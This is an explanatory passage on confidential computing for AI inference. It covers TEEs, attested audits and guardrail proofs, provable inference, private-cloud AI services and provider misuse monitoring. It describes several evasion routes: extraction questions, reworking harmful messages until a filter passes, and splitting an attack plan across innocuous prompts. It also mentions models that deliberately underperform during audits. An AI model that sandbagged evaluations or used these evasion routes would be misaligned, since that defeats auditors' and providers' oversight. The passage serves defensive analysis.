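CORDE's guarantees depend on a good deal of unchecked code. vLLM, which runs the model, isn't written in Rust, so users have to trust it to keep their data separate and not to contact the outside world. They also have to trust the code that identifies users, stores conversations and submits log entries. Shiina and colleagues deliberately made parts of the system fail and confirmed that nothing left the system without being recorded, but they acknowledge that such tests aren't a formal proof.

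A dishonest provider could also log text in a code that only it can read. The researchers assume it won't, because the suspicious entry would stay in the log. The ledger also depends on nobody being able to roll back its memory, but DDRop showed that someone with brief physical access to a server can make memory return old values. Even when everything works, the log reveals a leak only afterwards, and only to users who read it. At the benchmark's rate, a hospital running 1,000 agent tasks a day would have about 18,500 entries to review each day.

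### When the answer itself gives secrets away

A record of outgoing data doesn't prevent a model from including confidential details in an answer it is supposed to give. Suppose the hospital lets outside researchers question a model that has read its patient notes. The TEE hides the notes from the cloud company, but a researcher can phrase a question so that the answer names a patient.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that runs the model in a TEE and trains it to resist questions designed to extract the sensitive text word for word. A monitor checks each answer and paraphrases any that still seem to reveal something sensitive. When a question concerns a database, the model reads every record, because fetching only the relevant ones would show an observer which records those were. The parties can also request signed evidence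 about individual operations on their data.

Duddu and He report negligible leakage, even against attackers who knew the defence and adapted to it, while performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. Their experiments cover only the attacks they tried, and neither the training nor the monitor rules out a leak the way a memory check rules out a forbidden access.

### Attesting a test or a filter

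A program in the TEE can test a model, and the hardware can sign a report containing the score and hashes of the model and the test data as evidence of the result. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) introduced machine learning property attestation. It was meant for developers who may have to show a regulator that their training data are balanced without handing the data over, but it treated TEEs as hard to deploy and looked for another method. *Laminator* (2024) then used Intel's SGX to attest a model's accuracy, fairness and robustness. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends property attestation to large generative models. The person checking gets the expected values from a trusted authority, which would suit a hospital that can't evaluate models itself but gives it one more party to trust.

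Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a complete procedure for safety audits in *Attestable Audits*:

1. A TEE can first compress the developer's model to make it cheaper to test, and sign a statement that the small model came from the large one.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test, to a TEE that both have checked. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement of the score in a transparency log.
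3. When a user sends a prompt, a TEE loads the model, compares its hash with the log, and returns the answer with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them.

The prototype tested a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CPUs in Amazon's cloud, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. Using an unprotected CPU instead of the GPU raised the cost about 22-fold, to $2.61, and protection roughly doubled it again. A confidential GPU would avoid most of the added cost. Compression is a bigger concern. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test and the uncompressed one 58.9%, so an audit of one is only a rough guide to the other.

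Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' TEEs, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. But each extra TEE also receives the weights and the secret questions, and a single broken one can leak them. A signature also can't fix a bad test. The researchers mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluation, and the misleading score of such a model would still get a genuine signature.

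In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues apply the same idea to guardrails, filters that check an agent's answers or actions. To support a claim that its agent uses a certain open-source filter, a developer runs the filter in a TEE as part of a measured program. The program then loads the developer's private agent and passes all the agent's messages through the filter. With each answer, the user can get a report that contains the program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer.

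On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, generating answers and running the filter took 25–38% longer than outside a TEE. The report added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a larger rented machine, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent. In simulated attacks, the check detected every change to the filter, the report or the answer.

A true statement that a filter ran may still mislead people about safety. In the team's test, one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and each message it missed could carry a valid proof that the filter had checked it. A dishonest developer can also download the filter and rework harmful messages until they pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers and still presents a valid proof. They say nobody should advertise the system as proof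 of safety, and they want researchers to agree on which filters are good enough to require.

This objection is strong, because the people most likely to be reassured by such a proof are casual users, who won't examine the filter. The proof is more useful to a regulator or a hospital's security team that has tested the filter and wants to know that a supplier hasn't switched it off. The design also doesn't keep messages from the developer, because it assumes that the developer handles the conversation.

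### Proving which model answered

Attested audits and filters are only as trustworthy as the hardware's signature, which TEE.fail showed attackers can forge. A cryptographic proof that a particular model computed a particular answer does not require a trusted chip.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. After each answer, it computes a proof that those weights produce this answer to this prompt. The user can check the proof on an ordinary processor with only the commitment, the prompt and the answer. The proof is zero-knowledge, which here means that it hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

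Anthropic tested FlashProve on a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, and that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. The article also reports that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió una respuesta* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, which FlashProve would prove in about nine seconds at 110 tokens per second.

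FlashProve is a research prototype that handles at most 1,024 tokens, far less than a typical set of patient records. Its proofs cover an integer-arithmetic version of the model that always picks the most likely next token, while commercial services normally use floating-point numbers and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the integer version or accept a weaker check.

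The researchers used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol and a slow version of the checking program. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues give up certainty for speed in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The provider commits to every intermediate value the model computed, using a tree of hashes like the one in a transparency log. The user then checks a few of them:

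1. Pick a random neuron in the output layer.
2. Ask for its value, the values of the neurons that feed into it, and the weights between them.
3. Recompute the neuron's value from those inputs and compare.
4. Pick one of the inputs at random and repeat, layer by layer, until reaching the prompt.

The researchers first tried checking single random neurons. That worked badly because two models differed mostly in their late layers, so a check in an early layer usually passed. A path always ends at the user's own prompt, which the provider can't alter.

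This check takes the provider milliseconds, while an earlier system that produced full proofs needed about 15 minutes for a model of up to 13 billion parameters. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the check always detected a substitute model that behaved very differently. It isn't designed to detect one that behaves almost the same. The team only conjectures that nobody can forge a convincing set of values. Checking many answers helps against a provider that cheats regularly. If each check caught a trick 10% of the time, 50 checks would catch it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 99.5%.

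Anchuri and colleagues' proofs also reveal some weights and intermediate values, which is a serious problem mainly when the model is secret. *Sable* (2026) presents another proof system without zero knowledge and estimates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to combine sampling with secrecy. It checks random parts of the floating-point computation that the provider actually ran, but with the default settings a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more work.

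None of these systems hides prompts from the provider, which needs the plaintext to compute both the answer and the proof. Song's threat model explicitly assumes that the provider holds all user data. Zero knowledge protects the provider's secrets from the user, so a provider could prove that the promised model had summarised the hospital's records and still keep a copy of them. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds verification to methods that already hide the prompt, such as multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption, but these methods are still far too slow for the largest models. The hospital could instead ask for a proof from a model that runs in a TEE. If someone then forged the attestation report, the proof would still show which model had answered, but not whether the records had stayed secret.

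## How do AI companies combine these parts in services people use?

An AI service has to combine attestation, encryption, key release and GPU protection into one system, and a mistake in combining them can undo the hardware's protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic described one way to do this in a June 2025 reference design for builders. Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Google run services made from similar parts, and OpenAI began testing one with business customers in November 2026.

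### One prompt through the reference design

In the reference design, the cloud company owns the server. One program runs inside a TEE and handles plaintext. Other programs on the server start it and carry its messages, and it can reach the outside world only through a tunnel that they operate. If the hospital sends a patient's record to be summarised, the steps are as follows:

1. The protected program starts and creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs a report that includes the public key.
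2. The program copies in the encrypted weights and sends its report to the developer's key service. The service checks the report and returns the key to the weights in a form that only this program can open.
3. The hospital's software asks for the report, checks it, and encrypts the record with the public key.
4. The outside programs pass the ciphertext through the tunnel, and the protected program decrypts it.
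5. The protected program encrypts the record again for the GPU, which runs the model.
6. The protected program receives the answer from the GPU, encrypts it and sends it back to the hospital.

The protected program is only a loader. It decrypts weights and prompts, starts the model and returns the output. Its file can't contain any secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. A well-designed loader works with many models and seldom changes, so the hospital and the developer don't have to examine new code every time the developer releases a model.

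The design also allows weaker protection for prompts. The hospital can send its record over an ordinary encrypted connection to the cloud company, which decrypts it and passes it to the TEE. This protects the developer's weights just as well, but the cloud company can read the record. A hospital comparing services therefore needs to know whether its encrypted connection ends inside the TEE or at the cloud company.

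In step 5, the record passes through two protected areas, one on the processor and one on the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a version in which only the GPU holds the key. The processor would then forward ciphertext it could not read, and would not need a TEE. NVIDIA's confidential mode uses both areas, so the hospital still depends on the processor's memory protection.

The hospital, the developer and the cloud company all need to know that the loader doesn't leak. If the developer and the cloud company share the source code only with each other, the hospital has to trust them. Publishing the code lets the hospital inspect it, but whoever builds the loader could still add something. The parties can address this with reproducible builds, by using analysis tools to compare the finished loader with its source, or by having an outside organisation build it and publish its evidence.

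### Where the design can fail

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish flaws in the hardware and its firmware from mistakes the service's builder makes. Many of the possible mistakes involve the key service, because whoever controls it can obtain the weights without attacking the TEE.

One mistake is to leave old software on the approved list. Suppose the developer finds a flaw in version 3 of its loader and moves to version 4, but the key service still accepts version 3's measurement. An attacker who controls a server can start version 3, get a genuine attestation report for it, receive the key and then exploit the flaw to read the weights. Another mistake is to release the key to a TEE in debug mode, whose memory an attacker can inspect.

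The location of the key service also matters.

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | May already know how to check TEE reports | The cloud company, or a thief who takes over the developer's cloud account, can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| A machine the developer controls | Editing the cloud account's rules no longer releases the key | The developer has to build a secure service, check reports correctly and protect a connection over an outside network |
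| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | The service is hard to build, since some TEEs have no lasting storage for the key |

The loader may have bugs. It has to interpret data from servers it can't trust, and the host can pose as one of them and send malformed replies. Everything else inside the TEE adds to this risk, including the operating system and the libraries that run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty software image and adding only what the loader needs.

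The machines that build the loader are also an attractive target, because malicious code added there would run where the prompts and weights are in plaintext. A 2016 conference talk cited in the paper showed that the build tools for some SGX enclaves were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced them.

### Why weights need more than prompts do

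Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of prompts and the secrecy of weights as independent goals. A service can protect one without protecting the other. It can delete a prompt after answering it, but the developer keeps the weights for as long as the model is in use and stores copies in several places.

A thief can therefore copy the encrypted weights and try to decrypt them later. Someone might break into the key service years from now, or a quantum computer might break some of the encryption. The size of the weights is a further problem, because each cipher mode can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data under one key. The common mode AES-GCM also limits each message to about 64 gibibytes (2<sup>32</sup> blocks of 16 bytes). A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the developer has to split it and encrypt each part separately,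 with a different nonce.

The research institute RAND has defined five security levels for model weights. The top two are meant to withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups and leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable governments. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, provided that the TEE protects against physical attacks, creates and keeps the encryption key itself, and runs code that experts have audited. The physical-attack condition is difficult to meet today because Intel and AMD do not promise protection against the memory-bus attacks described earlier.

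The second condition rules out the first two rows of the table. For such models, the developer may even want to lock itself out of the weights. It could train the model inside a TEE, so that no plaintext copy of the weights exists outside one, or destroy the plaintext copy after encrypting it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights. These measures wouldn't make sense for prompts, because a service has to accept them continuously from users it doesn't know.

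### Anthropic's own version

Anthropic's plans for its own servers differed from the reference design. The company's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes two places where its software processes a user's prompt in plaintext. The API server decrypts the prompt, turns it into tokens and handles most of the request's logic. It then re-encrypts the tokens for the inference server, which runs the model.

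Most of the inference server is untrusted and has no access to plaintext. It sends encrypted data to a small trusted loader in a separate virtual machine, which decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. Engineers can change the untrusted part of the server often without weakening the protection.

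A security component called a trusted platform module records a hash of each stage of the loader's start-up, and a key server checks this record before the loader gets any keys. But Anthropic wrote that methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the buildings. Confidential computing normally treats the hypervisor as hostile. This version would protect the weights from an intruder in most of Anthropic's own software, but not from the cloud provider.

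It would also protect weights better than prompts, because the API server never receives the weights. Anthropic called the API server's security equally important but did not describe that security. The company said in 2025 that it was too early to predict which features would follow, and Shiina and colleagues still described the work as under way in November 2026.

### Services in operation

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. An iPhone handles simple AI requests itself and sends harder ones to this service in Apple's data centres. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing for WhatsApp. Google introduced Private AI Compute later that year. Shiina and colleagues list Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing, from 2024, among services built on confidential processors and GPUs.

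| Service | Hardware at launch | What outsiders can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips | Apple publishes the software its servers run, so that researchers can examine it |
| Microsoft Azure AI Confidential Inferencing | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Attestation rooted in the chip makers' keys |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | A review by the security firm Trail of Bits, and formal analysis of how the service ties its reports to connections |
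| Google Private AI Compute | Google's own AI chips | Neither source code nor a program file to inspect, according to *OpenPcc* |

Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so its users can't rely on one company to keep watch on another. The main check on Apple is that it publishes the software, which lets researchers look for code that copies users' data. But the researchers still depend on Apple's hardware to report accurately which software is running.

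Google's users have less to check. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that proposes an open system for running language models on commodity TEEs, argues that Google's assurances are hard to verify because the implementation is closed and Google offers no program file for inspection. *OpenPcc* also objects that Anthropic's 2025 paper gives a high-level overview without software that anyone could deploy. (The company Confident Security had introduced a project with almost the same name, OpenPCC, in November 2025, as Mortensen (2025), in *Introducing OpenPCC*, describes.)

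Meta's users have the Trail of Bits review, but it missed the relay attack described earlier, which researchers found with formal tools.

### Keeping one user from being singled out

A dishonest operator or an intruder might target one person. The attacker could route that person's requests to special software, which a transparency log makes visible, or to one server that it has physically tampered with, leaving the others intact.

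Apple, Meta and Google make the second trick harder by passing requests through a relay that another company runs. The relay knows the user's network address but sees only ciphertext, and the service receives the request without the address. Unless the two companies cooperate, the operator can't tell which request comes from the person it is targeting.

A relay that hides users' identities can limit the damage from an attack such as DDRop, which needs physical access to each machine. Suppose an attacker has tampered with one server out of 10,000, and the service assigns requests at random. A user who sends 100 requests has a chance of 1 − 0.9999<sup>100</sup>, or about 1%, of ever reaching that server. An attacker who could recognise the user could send all of that user's requests to it.

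This defence suits consumer services better than business ones. If the hospital signs in under its own account for billing, the provider knows whose requests it is handling, even if they pass through the relay. Services can accept anonymous tokens that prove a user has paid without revealing who they are, but a customer that sends thousands of patient records a day may still be recognisable.

### AI inside an encrypted messenger

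Meta's service has a further difficulty because WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end. Only the participants' devices hold the keys, so Meta's servers can't read the messages they carry. When someone asks WhatsApp's AI to summarize a conversation, a server has to decrypt the messages, which it does inside a TEE. The messages' privacy then depends on the chip makers, the TEE's code and nobody with physical access having tampered with the server, as well as on the cipher and the software on users' phones.

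People already paste private messages into ordinary chatbots, whose operators can read them, so a TEE is a clear improvement for the person who asks for the summary. The case is weaker for the others in the conversation, who wrote their messages expecting them to be readable only on the participants' devices and may not know that one participant has sent them to a server. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 make this concern harder to dismiss, since they broke up-to-date processors of the kind Meta uses.

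### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI first showed Private Inference at its developer event on 29 September 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers had begun testing what OpenAI labels an alpha version (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Faisal writes that prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing, in what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments, although the GPU has to compute on plaintext.

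The hospital could not yet evaluate this service as it could Apple's. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works, who was testing it, what it would cost or when it would launch. The project's leader said that OpenAI was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity to expand the service.

### Who watches for misuse?

Providers also want to know whether someone is using their models to plan a cyberattack, which is difficult when nobody can look inside the service. Checking each prompt by itself is easier, because an automatic filter can run inside the TEE and no employee needs to read the prompt. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that its trusted loader might one day refuse to run the model without a signature from a safety classifier.

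Attacks spread over many prompts are harder to detect. An attacker can divide a plan into questions that each look like ordinary research, so the plan is recognisable only when the questions are seen together. Any system that detects this has to keep some record of earlier prompts. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on who should keep it.

Anthropic at first chose to keep the record itself. Starting on 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company stored all prompts and answers for its strongest models for 30 days, on every platform that offered those models. This overrode earlier agreements in which Anthropic had promised business customers that it would store nothing. Anthropic had predicted that the policy would be unpopular, and Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that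 customers pushed back.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems review related interactions but OpenAI's staff don't see the content. The customer keeps the content on its own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the automated systems find a problem, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity.

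Anthropic then moved towards the same arrangement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September and began releasing in an early version on 23 November. Customers still have to keep their data for 30 days, but can now do so in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI began rolling out its own system in September, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

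| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content stays | The customer's cloud account, for 30 days | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers in the option under development |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, for content stored with OpenAI |
| What reviews it | Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service in occasional 15-minute scans | OpenAI's automated systems |
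| What the provider learns | That there is an alert, without the related data | The category and severity of the alert |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer, who may share content with OpenAI |
| Who is left out | Customers other than enterprises, who remain under the June policy | Users of consumer ChatGPT plans |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules have therefore become more alike than their original dispute suggested. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said the August disagreement was about where the evidence should be. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep the alert. Since November, Anthropic's enterprise customers have also been able to keep the evidence themselves.

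OpenAI's rule has one exception, for images that its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires the company to report. It keeps these images for staff to review, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement.

### Can customers verify the monitoring?

Both systems need provider-written software that reads the customer's content in plaintext. The customer has to trust that this software sends out nothing but the alert. Attestation could provide evidence of this, but OpenAI's August announcement mentions neither attestation nor TEEs. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible and verification the difficult part.

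Limiting the size of each alert helps. If an alert can name only one of 16 categories and one of 4 levels of severity, there are 64 possible alerts, so each one carries at most 6 bits of information (2<sup>6</sup> = 64). Even malicious software could not fit a patient's record into 6 bits, but a thousand alerts could carry 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes, enough for about a hundred words. The guarantee therefore needs a limit on the number of alerts as well as on their contents, and some way for the customer to check both. Shiina and colleagues make a similar objection to restricted outputs in general, and their system CORDE lets users read exactly what was sent out.

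In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes combining encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation so that safety checks don't depend on staff reading messages. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because filters have to change as attackers adapt, and someone outside the company has to examine the new measurement that each change produces.

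Filters make mistakes, so customers need a way to appeal. OpenAI's announcement says that customers can investigate an alert using their own records and may choose to share information if they disagree with it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that the company has said little about false alarms. If the filter mistakes the hospital's research on a dangerous virus for an attempt to make a weapon, the hospital may have to contest the decision by showing OpenAI the records that the system exists to hide.

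Leaving the evidence with the customer also assumes that the customer is honest. This is reasonable if the culprit is an employee or someone using a stolen account, because the hospital would want to investigate and has the records to do so. If the organisation itself is planning the attack, it receives the alert, controls the evidence and has no reason to help. The provider can still cut off the organisation's access, but it would be relying on the alert's category and severity level without having seen what the customer wrote.
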